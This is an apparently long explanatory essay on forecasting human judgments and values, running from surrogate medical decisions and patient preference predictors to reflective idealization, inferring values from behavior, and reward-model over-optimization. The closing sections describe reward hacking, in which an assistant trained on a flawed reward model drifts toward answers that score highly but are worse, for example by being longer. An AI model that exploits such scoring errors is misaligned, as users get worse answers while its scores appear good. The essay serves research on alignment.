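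*Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) used a school subsidy experiment in Mexico to test a structural model. In the model, parents decide each year whether to have another child, and whether each child will go to school, work for pay or stay at home. Todd and Wolpin fitted the model only to families who had not yet received any payment, then forecast how many children would go to school with the payments. They published the final version of the study as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006).

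The difficulty was that nobody had ever paid these families to send their children to school, so past data contained no responses to a subsidy. Todd and Wolpin used children's wages instead. Suppose a family has 1,000 pesos a month, its son could earn another 500, and the program pays 200 if he goes to school. The family chooses between 1,200 pesos with the son in school and 1,500 with him at work. A family outside the program that has 1,200 pesos and a son who could earn 300 faces exactly the same choice. If the two families have the same preferences, the unpaid family's decision is a forecast of the paid family's. (The sums are invented.)

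This turns much of the extrapolation into a comparison between situations that families already face. But it assumes that parents treat a peso from the government like a peso earned by their child, and Todd and Wolpin couldn't test this without data from after the payments began. They also had to assume that families without payments didn't expect to join the program later. As Lucas's argument implies, that expectation could have changed their decisions in advance. Todd and Wolpin found no strong sign that it had.

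The model accurately forecast school attendance for children aged 12 to 15, the group most likely to leave school. It forecast that 74.9% of girls and 77.1% of boys in families eligible for payments would attend, and 74.4% and 76.3% did.

But most of these children would have gone to school anyway, so total attendance is easier to forecast than the subsidy's effect. For girls, one forecast was that the subsidy would raise attendance by 10.1 points, and the measured effect was between 7.9 and 10.3 points. For boys, the model forecast an effect of similar size, but the measured effect was smaller and usually not statistically significant. The model had also underestimated attendance by a few points for children of this age in families without the subsidy, so the accurate totals may partly reflect errors that canceled out, as with BART.

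The forecasts were worst for children who had finished sixth grade but were behind in their schooling. The model overestimated their attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys. The group was small, so chance may explain part of the error. Still, their parents had the most difficult decision to make, and a policymaker who relied on the model would have overestimated what the subsidy would do for the children who needed it most.

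Structural models have also predicted less accurately than simpler ones. Todd and Wolpin describe an earlier model of job choice, which Wolpin and Michael Keane fitted to data on men aged 16 to 26 and used to forecast their jobs at later ages. It predicted white-collar employment better than a model without the structure and blue-collar employment worse. But in a study of retirement decisions at one firm, researchers fitted a structural model to data from before 1982, when the firm offered a bonus to workers over 55 who left. The model forecast the response better than a standard statistical model.

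Todd and Wolpin then used their model to forecast the effects of programs that no one had tried. It predicted that an unconditional payment of 5,000 pesos a year would raise schooling by only about a fifth as much as the subsidy, at a far higher cost. A single bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade would also raise average schooling less than the subsidy, and cost about 50% more. The experiment can't confirm either forecast, but it makes some forecasts more believable than others. The bonus works only if families plan years ahead, and the experiment provides much less evidence about whether they do than about how they respond to monthly payments.

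Both forecasts depended on describing the new situation with quantities that people already dealt with, such as minutes, dollars and a child's wages. A pig kidney can partly be described this way. If respondents only care how urgently Anna needs a human kidney and how long she would live with it, the hospital can use old surveys to estimate how much weight they give each factor and forecast their judgment of her case. But some respondents may feel that Anna has already had her turn. No patient in the old surveys had received a kidney before, so a structural model estimated from them would leave out this consideration, just as the points equation does.

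### What relatives know

Suppose Ben has a severe stroke while waiting for a kidney and can no longer communicate. His doctors need to decide whether to continue his dialysis. In most American states, they would ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, to decide as Ben would have, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into a "Counterfactual question" about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if he had been able to, and the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. Only the question requires prediction, and it concerns what Ben would have decided, not what he might have concluded after ideal reflection.

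*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the results of the same researchers' 2006 review of 16 studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients who could still decide said what they would want in imagined situations, such as whether doctors should restart their heart if they were in a coma and unlikely to wake. Their surrogates separately guessed the answers and were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those assigned by law. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), gives a median accuracy of 71% across studies that included dementia or other cognitive impairment, with a range of 33% to 100%.

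These percentages overstate the surrogates' skill when most patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a stroke. The surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but this was close to the rate expected by chance. The table compares the surrogates with a forecaster who always gives the patients' most common answer.

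| Choice offered to the patient | Surrogates right | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| The drug or a trial that adapts as results come in | 49% | 58% |

The surrogates did worse every time. A forecaster would first need to know the most common answer, which a survey of other patients could supply.

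The same data provide little evidence that knowing the person helps relatives predict the choices of unusual patients better than statistics can. Nineteen of the 200 patients wanted the procedure to remove the clot, and their surrogates guessed this for only two. But strokes and clinical trials are unfamiliar subjects, and a relative may know much more about how a patient feels about dialysis after years of it.

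There is only weak evidence that discussing treatment in advance helps surrogates predict patients' choices. Shalowitz and colleagues found that such discussions did not make surrogates more accurate, and *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, cites similar results. Some studies in the review on dementia did find a benefit. In experiments by Eyal and colleagues, people predicted others' opinions better after talking with them, but a general conversation about the end of life may not cover the question that doctors later have to ask.

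### Replacing relatives with statistics

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a rule, based on surveys of Americans' treatment preferences, that needs no information about the individual patient. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Those scenarios were probably easier than the rest, and the researchers had to decide how the rule applied to vague descriptions such as "unlikely".

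In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), a large survey would record people's treatment preferences along with characteristics such as age, education and religion, and a statistical model would estimate what a patient with Ben's characteristics would most likely want.

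Critics objected that even an accurate forecast of this kind would fail to respect the patient, because it would rest on other people's preferences and not on his own reasons. Brian Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 with a personalized version, a language model fitted to text written by or about the patient. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that doctors don't need the model if there is good evidence of what the patient wanted, and that the model has nothing to learn from if there isn't. This dilemma is a little too simple, because evidence comes in degrees. Ben may never have mentioned strokes but may have complained for years, in messages to his sister, about being tied to a machine. Still, it is unclear how much a model could add to what his sister would conclude from the same messages.

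The first test of a machine-learned predictor, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, including whether they would want treatment after a cardiac arrest. The best version was right up to 70.6% of the time. According to *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, a summary from the Technical University of Munich, it did as well as or better than the participants' relatives. How impressive the figure is depends on how evenly the participants were divided. If 68% of them, for example, gave the same answer, guessing that answer for everyone would have been almost as accurate.

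This predictor learned from survey data and was not a language model fitted to one person's writings. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, wrote that they had not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype of their proposal. They find the Swiss result encouraging, and note that two of its developers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had been among their critics. They also cite a study in which a language model trained on interviews predicted people's attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, which they say approaches the consistency of people's own answers two weeks apart. However, Binz and colleagues found that short lists of facts about a person made almost no difference to forecasts of that person's responses. Neither result comes from patients, so it is unclear which would carry over to medical choices.

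The comparison between relatives and statistics is weaker evidence about simulation than it seems. A relative may imagine being the patient, but she may also rely on what she knows about him, or not try to predict his wishes at all. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on his preferences. In another study it cites, 60% of the surrogates of African-American dialysis patients were unsure how the patient would feel about continuing life-sustaining treatment. A hospital can use these results to judge how far to trust relatives, but they don't show how well a person could predict a patient's choices by carefully simulating him if she knew his beliefs.

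### The answer nobody can observe

All of these tests compare a prediction with what people say while they can still decide. Once people lose that ability, no one can observe what they would say about their actual situation, and Earp and colleagues give several reasons why this can't be fixed. The patient may have left no record, and the doctors can't ask him. If they withhold treatment and he dies, he can never confirm the decision. If he recovers, his illness may have changed what he wants, so his answer may differ from the one he would have given before.

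Hospital records contain many resuscitation instructions, but these may reflect the views of doctors or relatives as much as those of the patient. In a post on a BMJ blog, a group of ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists described planning a program to help with resuscitation decisions. They soon had to ask whether it should learn the instruction in a patient's file or the one the patient would have wanted.

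The substitute answers are also imperfect because people change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life wishes stayed stable, but roughly 30% changed in ways that were hard to predict. A model or Ben's sister could therefore match everything he said last year and still be wrong about what he wants now.

Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing the ability to decide. Researchers could forecast these patients' choices from older information, then compare the forecasts with what the patients say shortly before losing that ability and, for those who recover, with what they say later. This would be a better test than asking healthy people to imagine a coma. But many patients lose the ability to decide without warning, as Ben did, and those who recover may want different things from those who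 never do.

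## Can anyone predict what people would judge on reflection?

Ben's sister has to work out what Ben would have decided about his dialysis, even if he would have decided in a hurry or on a false belief. If the hospital is writing a rule about pig kidneys that will last for years, it might prefer the one the public would support after learning the facts and thinking them over.

Researchers have measured how judgments change over a few minutes or a weekend. One careful attempt to predict people's slower judgments did only somewhat better than guessing. Philosophers also disagree about whether longer reflection would lead to a single answer that a forecaster could predict.

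This forecast is worth having because first answers can be poor. One respondent may pass Anna over because of the old fear about rejection, and another, who has young children himself, may favor Ben for that reason. The same concern arises for AI systems built to act on people's preferences. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that people's preferences are the right target, since some people are sociopaths or sadists. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommend theories that define value by what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

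### What counts as an ideal judgment

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a method for improving one's own judgments. A person starts from her considered judgments, leaving out any that she made while upset, with little confidence, or with something to gain. She then looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises one or the other, and continues until they fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. For example, a respondent may believe that the patient who has waited longest should always come first, but also be sure that a patient who will die this week must come before the others. Rawls's method allows her either to amend the principle or to give up the judgment.

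Roderick Firth had earlier, in 1952, defined a right act as one that an ideal observer would approve of. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine them all vividly, has no stake in the matter and no passions that would sway him, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. Richard Brandt soon objected that two such observers could still disagree, because normal human beings differ.

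Peter Railton and Michael Smith replaced the observer with an improved version of the person making the choice. In an example from Railton's 1986 paper *Moral Realism*, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk is hard to digest. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids, and Railton takes this to show what is good for Lonnie.

Smith adds that the improved person must reason correctly and have desires that fit together, and he expects people who met these conditions to agree in the end. He also insists that the improved person advises the actual one rather than setting an example. A squash player who has just lost badly may be so angry that he would hit his opponent if he tried to shake hands with him. His calm, rational self would shake hands, but would advise him to leave the court. Someone predicting a reflective judgment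 therefore has to forecast what the improved person would advise the actual one to do, which may differ from what the improved person would do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, applied the idea to all of humanity in 2004. He proposed that a powerful AI system should act on our "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. In his example, someone asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. A helper who knows the diamond is in box B should hand over box B. The AI system would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

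Christiano's proposal makes the reflective person into a calculation. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out to specify a goal for an AI system precisely enough that no one would have to write down what is good. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines the general approach as specifying an AI system's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. The 2012 version has two steps, as *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) explains them:

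1. Write a mathematical model of one person's brain.
2. Specify an environment in which that brain can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The goal is whatever it concludes.

Nobody can run this calculation, but it can still define a result. There is a definite number of primes below any enormous number, for example, even if no one will ever count them. An AI system would have to estimate the result, as mathematicians estimate the number of primes. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution, and claimed only that it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

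### Why a simulator seems better suited to this

An equation shows why reflective judgments are hard for an outside predictor. Let $f(x)$ be the share of the public that chooses Anna when first asked about case $x$, and $s(x)$ the change that reflection would bring. The hospital wants

$$r(x) = f(x) + s(x)$$

but its surveys contain information only about $f$. Any shift $s$ is compatible with them, so a larger survey doesn't help. If 60% choose Anna now, the data can't show whether 40% or 80% would choose her after a month of thought.

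The strongest case for simulators is probably that they could, in principle, calculate how people's judgments would shift on reflection. An operator can correct a simulator's false belief about rejection, give it more time and arguments on both sides, and see how its judgment changes.

However, the simulator's builders can test it only on judgments that people have actually made. Two simulators might give the same first answers but different ones after an hour of simulated thought, because a small difference in how they weigh arguments matters more as the arguments accumulate. A simulator that has matched people's judgments over ten minutes of thought has to extrapolate to predict their judgments after ten years, just as a points equation has to extrapolate from five years of waiting to nine. The process it copies may also change when people think for much longer than usual.

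An outside predictor is also less limited than the equation suggests, because researchers can collect answers people give after reflection as well as quick ones. If they record how the answers to some questions change with thought, a model can learn to predict how answers to other questions would change. This works for hours or days of thought, but no one can collect answers after centuries of it.

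### Reflection can take different routes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has some sympathy for the idea that people should value what an ideal version of themselves would value, but in 2021 he described its difficulties. One is that the values a person reaches may depend on how she reaches them. The books she reads, the people she meets and the order in which she meets them all shape what she comes to care about, and might keep doing so however long she reflects.

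Suppose a respondent accepts every good argument she hears unless it conflicts with one she has already accepted. She first hears that a waiting list is a promise, and concludes that Anna, who is first on the list, should get the kidney. Later she hears that kidneys should go to whoever needs them most, and rejects this because it would break the promise. If she had heard the arguments in the other order, she would have chosen Ben, who needs the kidney most, and rejected the argument about the promise. Either way, she has heard every argument and is content with her answer. A forecaster might find that 60% of possible orders lead her to choose Anna, but the hospital would still need a reason to treat the most common outcome as the right one.

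One response is to give the person all the relevant information, so that the order no longer matters. David Sobel argued in 1994 that this may be impossible. Some ways of life, such as that of an Amish person who has known nothing else, depend on not knowing the alternatives. A person who remembers living many other lives can't also experience such a life from the inside.

Carlsmith raises a related problem, which is that anyone who knew everything relevant would need a mind far larger than a human one. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons it could never explain to the present Carlsmith. The alternative is a world of happy puppies. By definition, Carlsmith would agree with this being if he went through the same process, but he can't tell whether it has discovered something precious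 or turned into someone else.

The same doubt arises with a novel Carlsmith imagines, which contains no false statements but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her has to decide whether an ideal version of herself would have read it. She would call it brainwashing before reading it and say afterward that it had opened her eyes. Scientists can judge a method by whether it leads to the truth, but if the outcome of reflection is supposed to define what is valuable, there is nothing independent to check it against.

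People might choose the method of reflection themselves, but their present preferences about it can be confused or mistaken. Some might choose a method that protects their current beliefs from all new evidence. Leaving the choice to their ideal selves is circular, like asking a group that disagrees about voting rules to decide by the best voting rule. A person's later approval of the method is weak evidence that it was a good one, since a process that turned her into an egoist would also leave her pleased with the result.

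Carlsmith considers two replies. Most routes of reflection might converge, and if they don't, they might still agree on a good deal. He thinks it unlikely that many of his possible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagree about other things. Similarly, almost anyone who reflected sensibly would reject giving a kidney to a patient whose body is certain to destroy it. But Anna's case was difficult because there were good reasons on both sides, and routes are most likely to diverge in such cases.

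He concludes that hypothetical selves can advise the actual person, who still makes the choice. In a reply, Christiano agreed that an improved self's judgment doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but thought it a useful guide when people are badly placed to work out the answer directly. He suggested small improvements, each of which the previous version of the person would approve. Another reply gave the example of someone trying to solve a philosophical problem while cold and tired, who would do well to rest first. These modest versions don't require the galaxy-sized mind, and researchers can test them, since a hospital can pay people to rest, read and think again.

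### A mind running for centuries

Christiano's original proposal requires a simulated person to think well for an extremely long time under conditions no one has experienced. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that each simplification in the model of the brain is also a decision about ethics. Hunger makes people less generous and less able to think, which is a reason to leave it out, but the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, may be part of what lets people feel for others. The builders would also have to decide whose brain to copy and how long to run it, and different choices could lead to very different conclusions.

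The novelist R. Scott Bakker uses the term "crash space" for situations in which mental habits stop working because their surroundings have changed. People's moral sense developed among other people, with limited time and consequences for what they did. A mind thinking alone for centuries would have none of these, and it might lose touch with what it once cared about, as people in long isolation sometimes do.

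Even an excellent simulator would make some mistakes. Imagine one that departs from what the real person would have thought at only one step in a thousand. The chance that it makes no such departure in a thousand steps is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

and centuries of thought would involve far more than a thousand steps. How much this matters depends on whether reflection converges. If different routes lead to the same conclusion, most departures will do no harm. If they don't, an almost perfect simulator could still end up somewhere the real person never would have.

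Convergence would therefore make reflection easier to simulate, but it would also weaken the case for simulating it. If nearly everyone reached the same conclusions after enough thought, an outside predictor could learn them from a modest number of people who had thought carefully.

Carlsmith imagines reducing the risk by having many copies of a person watch over each other, so that others can notice when one goes wrong. A reader suggested locking the exploring copies in a room and reading their conclusions only if they pass a lie detector test. But the copies have the same weaknesses, so an argument that misleads one may mislead them all.

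### From quick judgments to slow ones

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a model trained mostly on quick judgments can forecast what people would say after a few minutes of thought. Slow judgments are expensive to collect, but quick ones may help predict them. For example, a shopper's first impression of a product often helps predict her opinion after a week's use.

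Volunteers estimated the probability that a statement was true. Some statements called for rough estimation, such as that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and the volunteers could not look up the answer. They gave a first answer within 15 seconds, could revise it for another 60 seconds, and then had up to 180 seconds more. Other statements were claims by American politicians, which the volunteers could research online. For these, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The volunteers gave about 26,500 judgments in all.

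The researchers then hid some of the slow judgments and had several models predict them. In the hardest version, the training data included slow judgments for only about 3% of volunteer-question pairs. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated from the published squared errors.

| Forecast | Estimation | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 37 | 37 |
| Regression, with all slow judgments in the training data | 31 | 35 |
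| Regression, with about 3% of them | 34 | 36 |
| Average answer, given whether the statement is true | 33 | 33 |
| The correct answer, with full confidence | 46 | 49 |

The regression was the best or nearly the best model in each test, but on political claims it was hardly better than always predicting 50%. It lost little accuracy when most of the slow judgments were missing. That was partly because the volunteers' slow answers were not very different from their quick ones, so the result is weaker evidence for learning from quick judgments than it first appears.

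The model in the last row had the correct answer and predicted that people would reach it, and its forecasts were worse than saying 50% every time. A few minutes of thought made people more confident and somewhat more accurate, but their answers were still far from the truth. A forecaster who works out the best answer about Anna and assumes that the public would reach it after some thought may make the same mistake.

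The regression also ignored the question's content and the volunteer's identity. It used other people's answers to the same question, so it could not make a prediction for a question that no one had answered. Evans and colleagues tried language models that could read the questions, but with fewer than 2,500 questions for each task, the models fit the examples too closely to be useful. Today's language models could probably judge many of the statements without any training, which would remove part of this difficulty. That would help less with moral questions, which have no answer key.

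The researchers acknowledged the project's failings, and their slides, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (2018), have a joking subtitle about cleverly spending a million dollars without getting a conference paper. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds of the volunteers were equally skilled, in which case learning about individuals would not have improved a model's predictions. They recommended tasks that need more thought, where each extra minute improves the answer a little. They had begun one in which researchers judged how useful scientific papers were to their own work, which is closer to a question of value, but too few people took part.

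Ought, the organization that ran the project with researchers in Oxford, saw it as practice for a larger plan. According to Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, researchers would train a fast system to predict human judgments, use such systems to strengthen those judgments, and then train the next system on the strengthened judgments. Like the small improvements Christiano suggested, this would replace one large extrapolation with many small ones. Each step would depend on the one before, so an early error could carry through to the end unless people could check the results along the way.

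### A weekend of discussion

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988, measure considered opinions more directly. The organizers survey a random sample of the public and invite the participants to spend a weekend together. The participants read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators, and question experts who disagree. Then they answer the same survey again.

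Opinions often change a lot. In polls that Texas electricity companies held in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing national issues. Before it, about 80% of the Republicans thought undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to live in the country legally. Afterwards, about 40% did. The organizers also surveyed a control group that did not attend, so the week's news cannot explain such changes.

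A model fitted to the first survey would have been badly wrong about the second, however well it did on held-out respondents. How much opinions shift also depends on the topic. A deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, asked participants to discuss expanding the local airport and sharing tax revenue between towns. Residents had argued about the airport for years, and their opinions on it changed only slightly. Their opinions on revenue sharing, which few had thought much about, changed much more. Pig kidneys are more like revenue sharing, so the hospital should expect people's answers about Anna today to be a poor guide to what they would say on reflection.

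How people discuss a question also affects what they conclude. In 2005, Reid Hastie, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein organized discussions of climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants talked only with people from their own city, without the balanced materials and opposing experts of a deliberative poll. Both sides became more extreme, and the gap between the cities grew. In the 2019 poll, which mixed voters of both parties, the parties moved closer together. The comparison is loose because the people and questions were different, but it gives Carlsmith's worry about routes some support from real discussions.

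None of this rules out forecasting considered opinion, but a forecaster has to say what kind of consideration she has in mind. The question "What would the public think on reflection?" may have no answer, but the hospital can find out what share would choose Anna after a weekend with this booklet and these experts.

That question would be a good test for a language model. The fitted models described earlier learned mainly from people's answers in ordinary experiments, which contain little evidence about how a weekend of discussion changes minds. Letting a model reason for longer can substitute for that evidence only if its reasoning moves its answers in the same direction that discussion moves people's. In the tests of moral dilemmas, extra reasoning changed models' verdicts only slightly.

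The hospital could give a model the first survey and the booklet, record its forecast, and then hold the weekend. The model should be compared with a baseline forecast of no change. If 60% choose Anna beforehand and 45% afterwards, the baseline misses by 15 points, and a model that forecast 50% would have predicted two-thirds of the shift. The hospital could then hold a second weekend with a new sample and the same facts in a different order. If the two groups end far apart, the public has no single considered opinion about Anna for the model to predict, and the hospital will have to decide which weekend was fairer.

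## What does learning human values require of a predictor?

Suppose the hospital had a forecaster that perfectly predicted what the public would choose in any case, including Anna's. The hospital might still not know what people value. If respondents tend to pick whichever patient is listed first, the forecaster will reproduce that tendency, although nobody thinks a patient deserves a kidney for being listed first. A system that acts on people's behalf has to recognize the tendency as a mistake in order to ignore it.

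Christiano isolated this difficulty in 2015 with what he called the "easy goal inference problem". It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and the task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought the problem was wide open even in this form. Better predictions can't help because the table is already perfect, and a system that follows it will only mimic the person. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of their mistakes, which determines which parts of their behavior to keep.

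He allowed an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and their mistakes look like random slips. He doubted that such a simple model of error would work for designing a city or setting good policies. The hospital's rule about pig kidneys is that kind of policy.

### The same behavior from opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't settle the matter. They describe a person by two things: a reward function, which records how much she values each outcome, and a planner, which turns those values into behavior and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behavior. Here are two descriptions of a respondent:

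- She values a kidney for Anna at +1 and for Ben at 0, and picks what she values most. She chooses Anna.
- She values a kidney for Anna at −1 and for Ben at 0, and picks what she values least. She chooses Anna.

Reversing both the values and the planner leaves behavior unchanged. Any reward function fits any behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores it and does whatever the person was observed to do.

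The second description is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't reject it as needlessly complicated. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and a program for the second is hardly longer than one for the first. One of the very simplest descriptions is that the person values exactly whatever she does and never makes a mistake.

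A description that most people would find reasonable is probably much longer, because it must include the details of human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that a reasonable description is longer is a conjecture, and the whole result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language. But the reversed description alone shows that simplicity can't separate a person's values from their opposite.

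The hospital faces a less absurd version of the problem. Suppose respondents have always favored the patient who has waited longer, and would favor Anna too. Two explanations fit:

| What respondents value | How they choose | Their choice | What they would want the hospital to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting people keep their turn | Carefully | Anna | Choose Anna |
| Helping whoever is worst off | By habit, using years of waiting as a guide to need | Anna | Choose Ben |

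For patients on dialysis, both explanations usually lead to the same advice, so the hospital can copy the public's judgments without knowing which explanation is right. For the pig kidney, they lead to different advice, and even a perfect forecast of the public's verdict doesn't show which advice is right, because both explanations predict that verdict. Confusing values with mistakes therefore does the most damage in cases unlike past ones, because there the hospital can't safely copy people's judgments without understanding them.

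Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem about regret, which is how far a result falls short of the best possible one. If a system assumes nothing about how rational people are, then for any policy it chooses, some reward function that fits their behavior makes its regret at least half the largest possible. For example, if the worst possible policy would lose ten years of life per kidney compared with the best, then under some values consistent with the surveys, the hospital's policy loses at least five.

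### How wrong can the model of error be?

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would be enough to infer the rest. The hospital might make the modest assumption that people are usually right about their own reasons. It could then ask respondents why they count years of waiting. Their answers are also behavior, which Christiano's table would already include, so they are evidence about values only if the hospital makes that assumption.

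Most inverse reinforcement learning methods, which infer values from behavior, assume that people choose better options more often, with random slips. This assumption can lead to serious errors. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys the more expensive of two packages because she was effectively unable to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will wrongly infer that she values flashy packaging. In extreme cases of this error, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared the effects of various biases on such inferences and found that biases sometimes improved them, as long as the learner knew which bias the person had. Wrongly assuming random slips did far more harm than the biases themselves.

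Any model of human error will be imperfect, so it matters whether a small flaw in the model can cause a large error in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that it can in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any set of recorded actions, they could construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but for whom the learner infers badly wrong values. The example is contrived, because the person departs from the model at exactly the actions the learner happened to record.

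Under a further condition, they proved that the average squared error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the model of behavior. The condition is roughly that making an option more valuable never makes a person less likely to choose it.

They also tested this with ten people who played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed they were expert pilots could easily infer that they were aiming for a spot nearer the middle. As the researchers made the learner's model less like an expert pilot and more like the real players, its estimate of the target steadily improved.

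Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measured error by the distance between two sets of numbers, which can be tiny even when one set of values is the reverse of the other. They instead compared how two reward functions rank courses of action. By this measure, any error in the assumed discount rate (how much less people value later benefits than immediate ones) can produce values almost unrelated to the true ones.

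As a simplified example, suppose the learner assumes that a point next year is worth 0.90 points today. A bonus of 900 points now, followed by a charge of 1,000 points next year, then comes to 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0. The learner can't tell whether a person's values include this pair, because under that assumption it would never affect her choices. If her true figure is 0.91, the pair is worth −10 points, which may outweigh everything else she cares about. Because the bonus and the charge can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny error in the discount rate can matter.

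Most people would reply that nobody's values contain such a pair. Skalse and Abate similarly suggest limiting the reward functions the learner may consider, though the limits must not exclude the person's true values. They also suggest adding other sources of data. By contrast, an error about how random people's choices are does not harm the ranking. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, since one proves what can happen in the worst case and the other shows what happened with fairly natural biases. The worst case deserves more weight in a new situation, because the learner can't check whether its errors there are harmless.

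### Reward models and over-optimization

Developers of AI assistants already rely on outside predictors of human judgment. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train a reward model on their choices to give each answer a score. The formula that the hospital uses for Anna and Ben then predicts from the difference between two scores which answer people will prefer. The developers adjust the assistant until its answers get high scores. Apart from that formula, a reward model is close to a theory-free predictor.

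A forecaster of surveys meets whatever cases come along, but an assistant trained on a reward model searches for the cases with the highest scores. Some answers score highly because they are good, others because the reward model is wrong about them, and the search finds both. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers:

| Answer | How often the assistant gives it | True quality | Score |
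|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature that C has plenty of. In a held-out test on pairs of different answers, the reward model would be right 92% of the time, because C is rare. If the assistant drafts several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the average true quality rises from 0.74 with one draft to 0.84 with four, mainly because A beats B. With 100 drafts, at least one is C about 87% of the time, and the average falls to 0.47 because C gets the highest score.

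Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. Because human judgments are expensive, a large "gold" reward model played the part of the public, and they trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. When an assistant kept the best of many drafts, its true score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* measures how far the assistant's answers have moved from its original ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone by *d* = α/β. The researchers chose the formula from tests with up to 1,000 drafts and then checked it with up to 60,000, an approach much like the generalization criterion. A larger reward model or more comparisons reduced the fall.

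Their explanation is distribution shift. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns to favor length, and the assistant writes longer and longer answers, past the point where length helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline in methods that train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

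*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the exercise with a much larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, to measure how much more comparison data helps. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that quantity, 500 times as much data would give only about 40% more gain. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the results clearly rule out gains proportional to the amount of data. The distance one can safely optimize also grows only with the logarithm, so each doubling of the data allows the same small extra step. The researchers have not yet tested this with human judges.

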